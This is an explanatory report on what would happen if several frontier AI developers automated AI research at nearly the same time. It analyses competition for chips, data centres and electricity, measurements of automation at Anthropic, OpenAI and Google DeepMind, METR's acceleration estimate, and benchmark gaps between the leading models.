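# What happens if several AI developers automate AI research at about the same time: the race for computing power and electricity

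## The scenario and the terms needed to state it

Research automation means using AI systems to do the work of AI researchers and engineers: choosing what to test, writing the code, running the experiment and interpreting the result. Full automation means the work no longer needs people. Several frontier developers (companies that train AI models at or near the best available level), such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are working towards it. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic described the end point as a system that designs and develops its own successor, and added that nobody has reached it and that it is not inevitable. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz read the company's stock-market prospectus as making this its core business plan, with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails to achieve it.

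Suppose that two or three developers succeed in automating AI research within a few months of each other. Each then has a system that can do what its research staff do, and can run as many copies as its compute allows. Compute, short for computing power, means the chips a company can use and the calculations they can perform. If expert-level systems need about as much compute to run as today's models, one developer's present compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Such companies now employ thousands. Researchers would suddenly be plentiful, but there would still be a limited number of chips to run them and test their ideas. Every developer in this position would want more chips at the same time, largely from the same suppliers. The question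 is whether their rivalry would get chip plants, data centres and power stations built faster than they otherwise would be.

### How developers make a frontier model, and where the compute goes

Most of the work of developing an AI model comes before the final training run. Researchers test ideas on small models and extrapolate from the results, generate artificial training data, and train models that they never release. Experiment compute is the computing power used to test research ideas. The final run begins with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text by training on a very large body of data. The model then practises tasks in post-training and learns to follow instructions, reason and use tools. Inference compute is the computing power used to run the finished model, whether for paying customers or as an automated researcher.

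The final run takes a small part of the research budget. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, 9.6% of it on the final runs of released models. They found shares of 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies. Experiments probably account for a somewhat smaller share of the calculations than of the spending, because they leave chips idle more often than a final run does. Serving customers also takes a large share of compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's inputs, estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025 and about $2.7 billion on inference.

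The most detailed guess at how automation would change the split comes from *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*. The supplement follows a leading developer from 2024 to the end of 2027, by which time that developer's research is fully automated.

| Use of a leading developer's compute | 2024 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 20% |
| Generating training data | 20% | 22% |
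| Research experiments | 4% | 35% |
| Running automated researchers | 1% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 13% |
| Monitoring AI systems | 2% | 4% |

Dean deliberately kept the share of chips that run automated researchers low, at 6%. A larger share would add research labour, which the developer already has in abundance, and leave fewer chips for the experiments its researchers need to run. In this scenario, a developer that has automated its research wants more chips mainly for experiments.

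Dean called these numbers a best guess, and the 2024 column looks doubtful. It shows training runs using ten times as much compute as experiments, whereas Denain and Wu found that final runs were a small minority of research spending. Part of the gap may come from a difference in definitions, since Denain and Wu counted only the final runs of released models. If their estimate is more accurate, developers were already spending heavily on experiments before automation, and the shift towards experiments would be smaller than the table suggests. Better figures may come, as Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) proposes compute allocation as one of three things that the public should be able to track.

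### Chips, data centres and power

Analysts often count compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia's H100 chips that would match a given stock of hardware, or in gigawatts of AI capacity, a measure of the electricity that data centres can draw. The number of H100-equivalents per gigawatt rises over time because newer chips do more computing with each watt. OpenAI disclosed 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) converts to roughly 100,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents. A gigawatt therefore supported about half a million H100-equivalents at the first date and nearly 900,000 at the second. As long as chips keep improving, compute can grow faster than the electricity supply, so a shortage of electricity limits it less tightly.

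A chip can't be used until it is installed in a building with cooling and a power supply. Chip plants, data centres and power plants have different owners, and each has its own lead time, the delay between ordering a piece of infrastructure and first using it. New compute can't come into use until the slowest of them is ready. The large sums involved make coordination hard. If the trends extrapolated in Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* continue, the largest models of 2030 would need hundreds of billions of dollars of investment, and training them would take gigawatts of power.

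Frontier developers mostly rent this equipment. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. Anthropic has signed contracts that will cost it $542–567 billion for computing power and the facilities to house it (Forlini 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Its main cloud suppliers are Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are also its investors, its customers and competitors that use the chips themselves. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that they could put their own needs first. To depend on them less, it has begun to lease data centres from other partners, who find the land, the power and the buildings. A developer that "spends on compute" is therefore usually signing a long contract, while another company decides whether to build the data centre.

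### The argument as five premises

The claim that simultaneous automation would speed up construction rests on a chain:

1. Several developers automate AI research within months of each other.
2. Automation makes compute more valuable to them.
3. Being level with a rival makes each of them spend more on it.
4. The spending produces new capacity and not only higher prices.
5. The capacity arrives soon enough to matter.

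The conclusion needs all five. If each had an 80% chance and they were independent, the chance of all five holding would be about one in three. They are not really independent, though. For example, if automation made compute far more valuable, developers could raise the money more easily, and suppliers would have more reason to build.

Simultaneous automation is a forecast. Observers can measure how much research AI does today and how far apart the leading models are, but they can't determine from these measurements when AI will take over the last human research task, or whether the gaps between models will still be small then.

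The value of compute after automation is also a forecast, but one based on a mechanism. Automated researchers run on inference compute instead of drawing a salary, so developers need chips for research labour as well as for experiments. Once labour is cheap, experiments become the scarce input. The value of an extra chip then depends on how easily research labour can stand in for compute, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. Developers would pay a great deal for more compute if careful thought cannot replace many experiments, because scarce compute would then limit progress. If it can, they could get much further on the chips they have. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* quotes two people who disagree about how likely an explosion of progress is, but who both point to limited compute as a constraint. Ege Erdil, co-founder of the AI-training company Mechanize, doubts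 that automating research effort would achieve an enormous amount by itself. Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought calls limited compute the strongest objection to runaway software progress, but worries that AI might find a way around it.

So far there is only indirect evidence on whether rivalry raises spending. Anthropic describes the market for compute as "intensely competitive" in its prospectus. But Forlini reports that the company took in $11.6 billion of revenue in the second quarter of 2026 against $5.6 billion of compute costs, and a business with those figures would be buying chips even if it had no competitor in research. To attribute spending to rivalry, one would have to know what each company would have spent without it, and nobody can observe that.

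The effect of spending on capacity is the easiest link to check now, because the market is already under strain. So far, spending has both added compute and raised its price. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, and the price of renting an AI chip for an hour then rose by about 30% in the early months of 2026. Some of the largest deals add nothing to the total. For example, Anthropic agreed to pay xAI, a rival frontier developer, up to $15 billion a year to rent part of one site and all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with about 300,000 H100-equivalents.

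The timing depends on how fast computing capacity grows, which can be measured, and how fast automated research would go, which no one has seen. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, and builders' schedules are often public. Chan and colleagues stress that a developer can put a better model to work on research almost at once, while hardware gains usually take years of manufacturing and construction. They therefore concentrate on a software-driven intelligence explosion, a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress with the stock of chips held fixed. If such an explosion ran its course in a year, a data centre ordered on the first day might open too late to affect the contest, but it could be decisive if research stalled for lack of computing power to run experiments.

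Much of this race does not require full automation. Developers are already bidding against each other, and their suppliers' capital expenditure (money spent on lasting assets such as chips, buildings and power plants) is heading for $1 trillion a year. The scenario's effect is only what full automation would add to this boom.

### From one machine to several companies

Chan and colleagues trace the idea of AI systems that design their own successors to a 1951 lecture by Alan Turing and to the mathematician I. J. Good. Good argued in 1965 that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that surpassed people at all such activities "could design even better machines", and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. His argument does not cover companies, rivals, or what the better machines would be built from.

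In *From AGI to Superintelligence* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner imagined the equivalent of 100 million automated researchers, running on the chips that a leading developer would have by about 2027. He concluded that they could make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year. He thought limited compute for experiments was probably the most important obstacle, but that a millionfold increase in research effort might still make progress ten times faster, because automated researchers could avoid bugs, choose experiments better and learn more from small ones. He also reported an objection from a friend, James Bradbury, who asked why tens of thousands of academic researchers contribute so little to progress at the frontier if extra research effort matters so much. One possible answer is that academics lack chips, which would be evidence that limited compute does slow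 research.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) turns the idea into a month-by-month story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, with the other developers 3–9 months behind. OpenBrain automates coding in early 2027 and then AI research as a whole. A Chinese rival with far less compute steals one of its models to keep up. Kokotajlo and colleagues chose 2027 as the single most likely year, and explained in later notes that their median dates were further off.

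*AI 2027* has one leader in software, but its compute forecast spreads computing power more evenly across companies. Dean projected that by the end of 2027 the leading company would use 20% of the world's AI compute, Google's frontier research 16% and xAI 12%. More recent forecasts put the top companies even closer together. In *AI 2027*, the leader, OpenBrain, has 6 gigawatts at the end of 2026. In May 2026, Epoch AI cited outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have 5–6 gigawatts by the end of the year.

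Two or three evenly matched companies of that size would face a different problem from OpenBrain's. A developer that is clearly ahead can grow by taking a larger share of existing chips, since those who have fallen behind may be willing to rent theirs out, as xAI did. Evenly matched rivals would all want to keep their chips. They could still expand into compute used by others, since Epoch AI estimates that the five best-supplied developers together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. But this would not last long. In Epoch AI's illustration, two companies that together start with 20% of the total and quadruple their compute every year, while the world's stock triples, hold about 80% within five years. The limit comes sooner if four or five developers are growing that fast. After that, none of them could expand faster than the world makes chips and connects them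 to power, except by taking compute from another.

Rivals would also divide the experiment compute between them. A single leader can run each important experiment once and give all its automated researchers the result. Three companies that keep their findings secret would run many of the same experiments three times, so the same number of chips would produce less progress in total, and each company would run short of compute sooner.

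## How far AI research has been automated at each developer

A developer may describe how far it has automated its research using any of four measures. The first is the share of its code that AI writes, which can be nearly all of it while the company is still a long way from full automation. The second is the share of research tasks completed without human help by AI agents, which are programs that use software tools to work through a task by themselves. The third is the share of projects that AI leads, deciding what to do next while people supervise. The fourth is an estimate of the overall speed-up, meaning how much faster the developer's models improve than they used to, or than they would without AI.

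A research project might take 100 working days without AI: 15 to choose and design experiments, 25 to write code, 35 to wait for experiments to run, and 25 to interpret the results and fix what went wrong. If an AI agent writes 90% of the code, and the researchers spend 2.5 days writing the rest and 5 days checking the agent's work, the project takes 82.5 days, which is only 1.2 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the project would go only 1.33 times as fast. If the project consists of 40 tasks and the agent finishes 10 of them alone, its share of tasks is 25%, but its share of projects led is zero because people chose the question and directed the work.

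The share of code written by AI can also rise without saving anyone work. Agents make code easy to produce, so researchers ask for tests, tools and charts that they would never have written themselves. If an engineer writes 1,000 lines a month, as before, and has an agent add 9,000 more, AI writes 90% of the code.

In August 2026, Anthropic's model Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code that went into the company's production systems, but Anthropic did not yet believe that its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Experts disagree about what such heavy use of AI inside the leading companies means. Some see it as a sign that full automation is coming, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing software tools, according to *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report by Toner, Beers and colleagues.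 Both groups would expect the share of AI-written code to rise, so that figure can't settle the disagreement.

### Anthropic

Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026), an article on the news site Infobae that draws on a securities filing. Infobae also reports that the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. At 45 times the volume, engineers who wrote only 2% of the code themselves would still each write about 90% as much as in 2024.

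Anthropic does not equate code with productivity. Earlier in the year, when the amount of code per engineer had risen eightfold, the company said that figure almost certainly overstated the true gain in productivity, according to the news site Tokenfeed. The estimate from a survey of 130 employees was fourfold, and the company thought the real gain was somewhat lower.

A fourfold productivity gain would be enormous if it applied to everything that staff do. Redwood Research's post *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives one straightforward meaning of such a gain: Anthropic would be equally happy to lose its AI systems if all its technical employees could work four times as fast, including in meetings and when thinking as well as coding. The post considers a gain of that size very unlikely. Staff surveys also measure such gains poorly. METR (2026), a nonprofit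 that evaluates AI models, reviewed a survey in Anthropic's February risk report and found that it provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse answer options and framing. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

Anthropic's estimate of how much work AI leads is closer to what the scenario requires. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's models rated the work, and people supervised the work that Claude led. The rise is too steep for a small change in the rating to explain all of it. The 26% figure is less certain, because it depends on how the raters distinguish leading a piece of work from doing most of it under direction, and because a model may rate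 a similar model's work generously.

Leading research also takes judgement about what to try next. Anthropic tested this separately by comparing Claude's choice of the next step with the human researcher's at difficult moments in real research sessions. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time in April 2026. A research project is largely a series of such decisions, but the test covered only single steps, and a researcher who usually chooses the next step well can still spend months on the wrong question.

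### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most thorough outside evidence on any developer is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Chan and Huamani (2026) report for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that Anthropic invited METR. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems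 or unreleased models.

The central estimate is based on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval covers only part of the uncertainty. When METR made reasonable changes to its method of analysis, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and that a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising.

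The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of its apparent acceleration is not real and the lower figure is more accurate. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, so that the rivals' scores obscure a real acceleration. Nobody outside the company can yet tell which is right. The 1.9-fold figure comes from Anthropic's models on Anthropic's index, so it does not show that every frontier developer has accelerated by as much.

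METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. On the simplest reading, progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before and would have been about 1.2 times as fast without the additional help from AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the most obvious other explanation, did not cause the acceleration. Factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

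AI produced this large speed-up without running the research. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, although researchers described "signs of life" that suggested it might soon. Much of the work that Claude led in August, 26% of the total, was therefore probably not the most important. Because a large speed-up does not require full automation, developers may want more compute for automated researchers well before AI can do all the research.

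Readers have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. It did so to protect information that could help other AI developers move faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, intermediate measures, forecasts and details of bottlenecks. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but the public can't check the analysis behind that finding. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR disclosed that one member of its team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

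METR's staff had not expected substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors). They therefore do not seem to have been looking for a large number. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Outsiders could miss the acceleration, Mowshowitz explains, because the scores of released models fit a steady pace with a single jump when Anthropic's Mythos model arrived. The acceleration becomes clear only when one adds the models that Anthropic uses internally and has not released.

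Anthropic's statements were close to METR's result but more guarded. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. According to Brinsa, Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

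The exact number matters to Anthropic because its safety policy sets a threshold at two. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the automation of research is a plausible cause. The company wrote in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, believes it already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed its early warning threshold. The uncertainty runs from 1.3 to 3, so no measurement can show whether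 the company is above or below two.

### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind also tracks its progress with an internal capability index, but in October 2026 it reported that the index had risen at a steady rate, with no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) by the news site Decrypt. AI wrote most of Google's production code by then, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

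Weeks later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, gave a different account. In an interview published on November 29, he called recursive self-improvement, in the sense of AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

The two accounts can both be true. AI could contribute a great deal to each new model without raising the overall pace if the remaining improvements are getting harder to find and AI's help only makes up for that. The company's position may also have changed between the two statements, or Kavukcuoglu may have been overstating ordinary coding help. The October report deserves more weight as a measurement because it compared progress over time, whereas the interview offered a judgement about causes and gave no rate.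 Even so, a steady index is weak evidence that Google DeepMind has fallen behind in automation, because the steady rate may have been fast, and METR's results on Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending only on the method used.

### OpenAI

OpenAI has published the most detail on individual tasks. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI says this researcher would work under human supervision, so the goal falls short of full automation.

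OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimated that in October the company's agents completed unaided 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference. A developer whose agents monitor training runs well but write inference code badly still needs engineers, and it can't make up for the weakness by running more copies of the same agent.

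OpenAI measures agents' success with an AI classifier, according to its September report. The classifier reads records of the agents' work, estimates how long each task would have taken a person and decides whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI leaves out cases with an uncertain outcome, which may well include much of the open-ended work. It also counts only tasks that researchers chose to hand over. Researchers may give agents harder tasks as they come to trust them, which would hold the success rate down even as the agents improve. Or they may learn which tasks to avoid, which would push the rate up.

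Agents also needed more help on longer tasks. A person stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of work, using an Epoch AI scheme that covers deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the output, and people still set the priorities and chose which results to pursue.

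Agent labour has still grown quickly. Until June 2026, OpenAI's agents worked fewer hours than its research staff. By mid-August they were working 3.1 hours for every hour of human labour. The agents' hours are running time, and an agent may spend many of them on a task it fails. Experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but OpenAI points out that its compute had grown significantly too. It does not expect overall progress to keep pace with these measures, because the tasks that are hardest to automate take up a growing share of researchers' effort, and compute may become a tighter limit as other bottlenecks ease.

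Spending on agents directly affects demand for chips. The median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices in mid-August, and $2,400 a day in figures that the company published in November, or $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. The heaviest users used up to $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen. OpenAI's costs are presumably lower than its list prices, but it is already using inference compute as research labour on a large scale, even though its agents fail at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks they receive.

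### METR's time horizons

Each company's figures describe different tasks, but METR tests all models on the same tasks. It first records how long people with the relevant skills take to do each one. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons now double about every 3.6 months. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

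OpenAI's results seem low by comparison. If a public model can complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours, agents inside OpenAI should complete far more than 46% of tasks that take two to four hours. The most likely explanation is that the tasks differ in kind. A benchmark task comes with clear instructions, everything needed to do it and a definite test of success. A task inside a research company may depend on an unfamiliar codebase, on what colleagues tried last month, or on what the researcher had in mind but did not write down. The two methods also estimate human working time differently. Even with some allowance for that, the real research tasks that agents can complete about half the time seem to be several times shorter than their benchmark time horizon.

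Judgement is the largest omission from the 27-hour figure. Developers can train a model intensively on work that a computer can check, such as coding and mathematics. Training is much harder when success is ill-defined or takes months to confirm, as with choosing a research direction. METR's update therefore included some tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, as Kinniment and colleagues also found, but the 27-hour figure does not measure their ability on those tasks.

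Time horizons are also based on success half the time, which is too low a rate for work that nobody checks. The update covers only public models, while the developers do their research with unreleased ones, so the published horizons underestimate the abilities of a leading developer's best models. But the horizons are measured only on checkable tasks, so they overestimate what its agents can do in research, and nobody knows how far the two errors cancel.

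### Comparing the developers

The companies' figures cannot be compared directly because they count different things, and each can rise for reasons other than faster research.

| Figure | Developer and date | What it counts | What else could raise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 90% | Anthropic, September 2026 | Code contributions that AI wrote | Code that nobody would otherwise have written |
| 26% | Anthropic, August 2026 | Research and development work that AI led | Generous ratings by Anthropic's models |
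| 46% | OpenAI, October 2026 | Two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents completed unaided | Researchers handing over easier tasks |
| About 12% | Google DeepMind, October 2026 | Code changes that needed no human steering or contribution | Smaller and simpler code changes |
| 1.9 times | Anthropic, October 2026 | Rise in index scores compared with the earlier rate, by METR's estimate | An unusually slow earlier period |

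Anthropic's 90% and Google DeepMind's 12% measure different things, so the gap between them does not show that Anthropic is far ahead. Anthropic's figure is the share of code that AI wrote, while Google DeepMind's is how often AI wrote code without human guidance. By Anthropic's measure, Google DeepMind would also report that AI wrote most of its code. Anthropic might report a low number by Google DeepMind's measure, since its engineers still direct and review what Claude writes.

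The speed-up figures are the most comparable, because Anthropic and Google DeepMind each compared the growth of a capability index with its past growth. They suggest that AI had sped up progress more at Anthropic than at Google DeepMind by October 2026, but the evidence is weak. Each company runs its own index, METR examined only one of them, and the result for that one fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when other developers' models were included. Even a perfect measure of acceleration would not show whose models are best, because a developer that doubles a slow pace may still be moving more slowly than a rival whose pace has not changed. Benchmark comparisons between released models address that question more directly.

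Trends are better evidence than current levels of whether several developers will automate research within months of each other. The share of work that Claude led at Anthropic rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, and the share of tasks that OpenAI's agents completed unaided doubled in seven months. Both companies still rely on people to choose what to pursue. The writer Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's figures and estimated that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly be near full automation by the end of that year. OpenAI's target of March 2028 is only a few months later, but the two dates are weak evidence that the companies will finish close together. Todd extrapolated to near-full automation from half a year of self-rated data, while OpenAI's date is a company goal for a system that people would still supervise. Moving from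 a supervised system to near-full automation would require success at the judgement tasks on which METR's models failed, which could take a developer a month or years.

Better measurements would be possible with little new research. OpenAI argues that the law should require companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement, and it wants shared standards of measurement. METR recommends larger staff surveys with finer answer options, and measures that give earlier warning. To compare developers, an evaluator would need the same access at each one that METR had at Anthropic, and would have to apply one definition of AI-led work and one set of benchmarks to both released and unreleased models. Competition between the companies makes this difficult, as Anthropic's redactions show, because the estimates of algorithmic progress that would most help the public judge who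 is ahead are also the ones a company least wants its rivals to see.

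## How close the leading developers are to one another

Companies that order data centres three or even six months apart are bidding for much the same chips and electrical equipment. In a race for equipment, a gap of up to about six months can therefore reasonably count as "near the same time". Two companies six months apart could have nearly equal or very different models, depending on how fast the leader is progressing.

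### Leads in time and leads in capability

A developer's lead in calendar time is the number of months by which it reaches a given capability before a rival. Its lead in capability is how much better its models are than the rival's on a given day. If the calendar lead is T months, the capability lead equals the progress the leader has made in the last T months. At time t, this is the integral of v(s) from t − T to t, where v(s) is the leader's pace of progress at time s.

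Suppose one company automates its research on January 1 and another on April 1. If the first company keeps improving its models at the old pace, it will be three months of progress ahead by April. If automation makes it ten times as fast, its lead will equal thirty months of progress at the old pace. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the two leads equal about 3.5 and 35 points.

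| Leader's pace during a three-month lead | Lead in months of ordinary progress | Lead in index points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3 | 3.5 |
| Twice ordinary | 6 | 7 |
| Rising evenly from ordinary to ten times | 16.5 | 19 |
| Ten times ordinary | 30 | 35 |

OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, scored 137 in September 2024. A 35-point gap is nearly as large as the gap between o1-mini and the best public models of November 2026.

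The later company then goes through the same acceleration. If it follows the same path, it stays three months behind, but the gap in capability grows while progress speeds up and shrinks once progress slows. If a limit such as a shortage of compute for experiments stalls the leader, its rival can catch up without ever moving faster than the leader did.

### What the benchmarks show

To compute the index, Epoch AI first estimates how difficult each benchmark is and how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones (*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, 2026). It then gives each AI model the score that best predicts its benchmark results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

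Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on its release on November 9, 2026, five points above the previous record of 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). At 14 points a year, that lead is about four months of progress. By November 17, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly level with Fable 5.2, and the two led the index when Hong (2026) tested them on office tasks in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* OpenAI must have been well advanced with the newer model when Anthropic released its own. The gap between one company's new model and another's old one therefore depends heavily on where each company is in its release cycle.

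Google DeepMind was close behind in the autumn. On October 23, an earlier issue of *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) listed Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at 169 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 166. The three-point gap, about two and a half months of ordinary progress, was the smallest between Google and the frontier since February.

Gaps this small are hard to measure. The 90% interval for a single model is often six points wide, or about five months of progress. Direct comparisons between two models are more precise, presumably because many errors affect both alike. Bogaart and colleagues estimated a 72% probability that GPT-6 Astra was more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, and a 99% probability that it was more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. Scores also change as new results come in. Astra's rose from 166 in an earlier analysis to 169 by late October, a revision as large as the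 gap between OpenAI and Google.

The order of the leading models also depends on the type of work. The earlier analysis, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee), reported that Astra set a record in mathematics but scored 164 on software engineering, against 167 for Fable 5.1. The same pattern appeared in late November on GDPx, a benchmark of 206 tasks in subjects including chip design and AI research. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but called it bad at software engineering. An overall score could hide a lead in the skills needed to automate AI research, though nobody knows which mix of skills that is.

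Epoch AI found that GPT-4 held first place on the index for about a year from March 2023, and that no later model has led for much more than three months. Companies' leads have lasted about twice as long as their models' leads, because a company can stay in front by replacing its own best model. The release dates in Epoch AI's data show that OpenAI held first place among public models for seven months, from April to November 2025. Google then led for three weeks, after which OpenAI led for another six months, until Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Companies' leads have also been narrow, and Fable 5 took first place by less than one point.

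### Two refutations in one month

In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a famous conjecture that many other results in computer science depended on. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the task of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a certain kind of logical formula. It held that any method needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of variables. On October 26 OpenAI released a refutation by its AI with a computer-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow (2026) describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Anthropic posted its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and reported that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on October 16 with no human input.

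Anthropic's model found its algorithm ten days before OpenAI published, so it can't have learned the algorithm from OpenAI's paper. This is better evidence of equal ability than two similar benchmark scores, which companies can raise by training for the test. The ten days don't measure either company's lead, because they run from Anthropic's discovery to OpenAI's publication, and OpenAI's system may have found its proof earlier. Also, a computer can check a proof, so two companies could be equally good at proving theorems but differ considerably in how well they choose which experiments to run.

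### Chinese and open-weight models

Every model that has led the index since 2023 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months over that period, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months, according to Epoch AI. The best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are now mostly Chinese. Since January 2026, they have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points, according to another Epoch AI analysis. Scores usually rise 14 points a year, so an 8-point gap would equal nearly seven months, not four. This discrepancy probably arises partly because scores rise in steps, with each new release.

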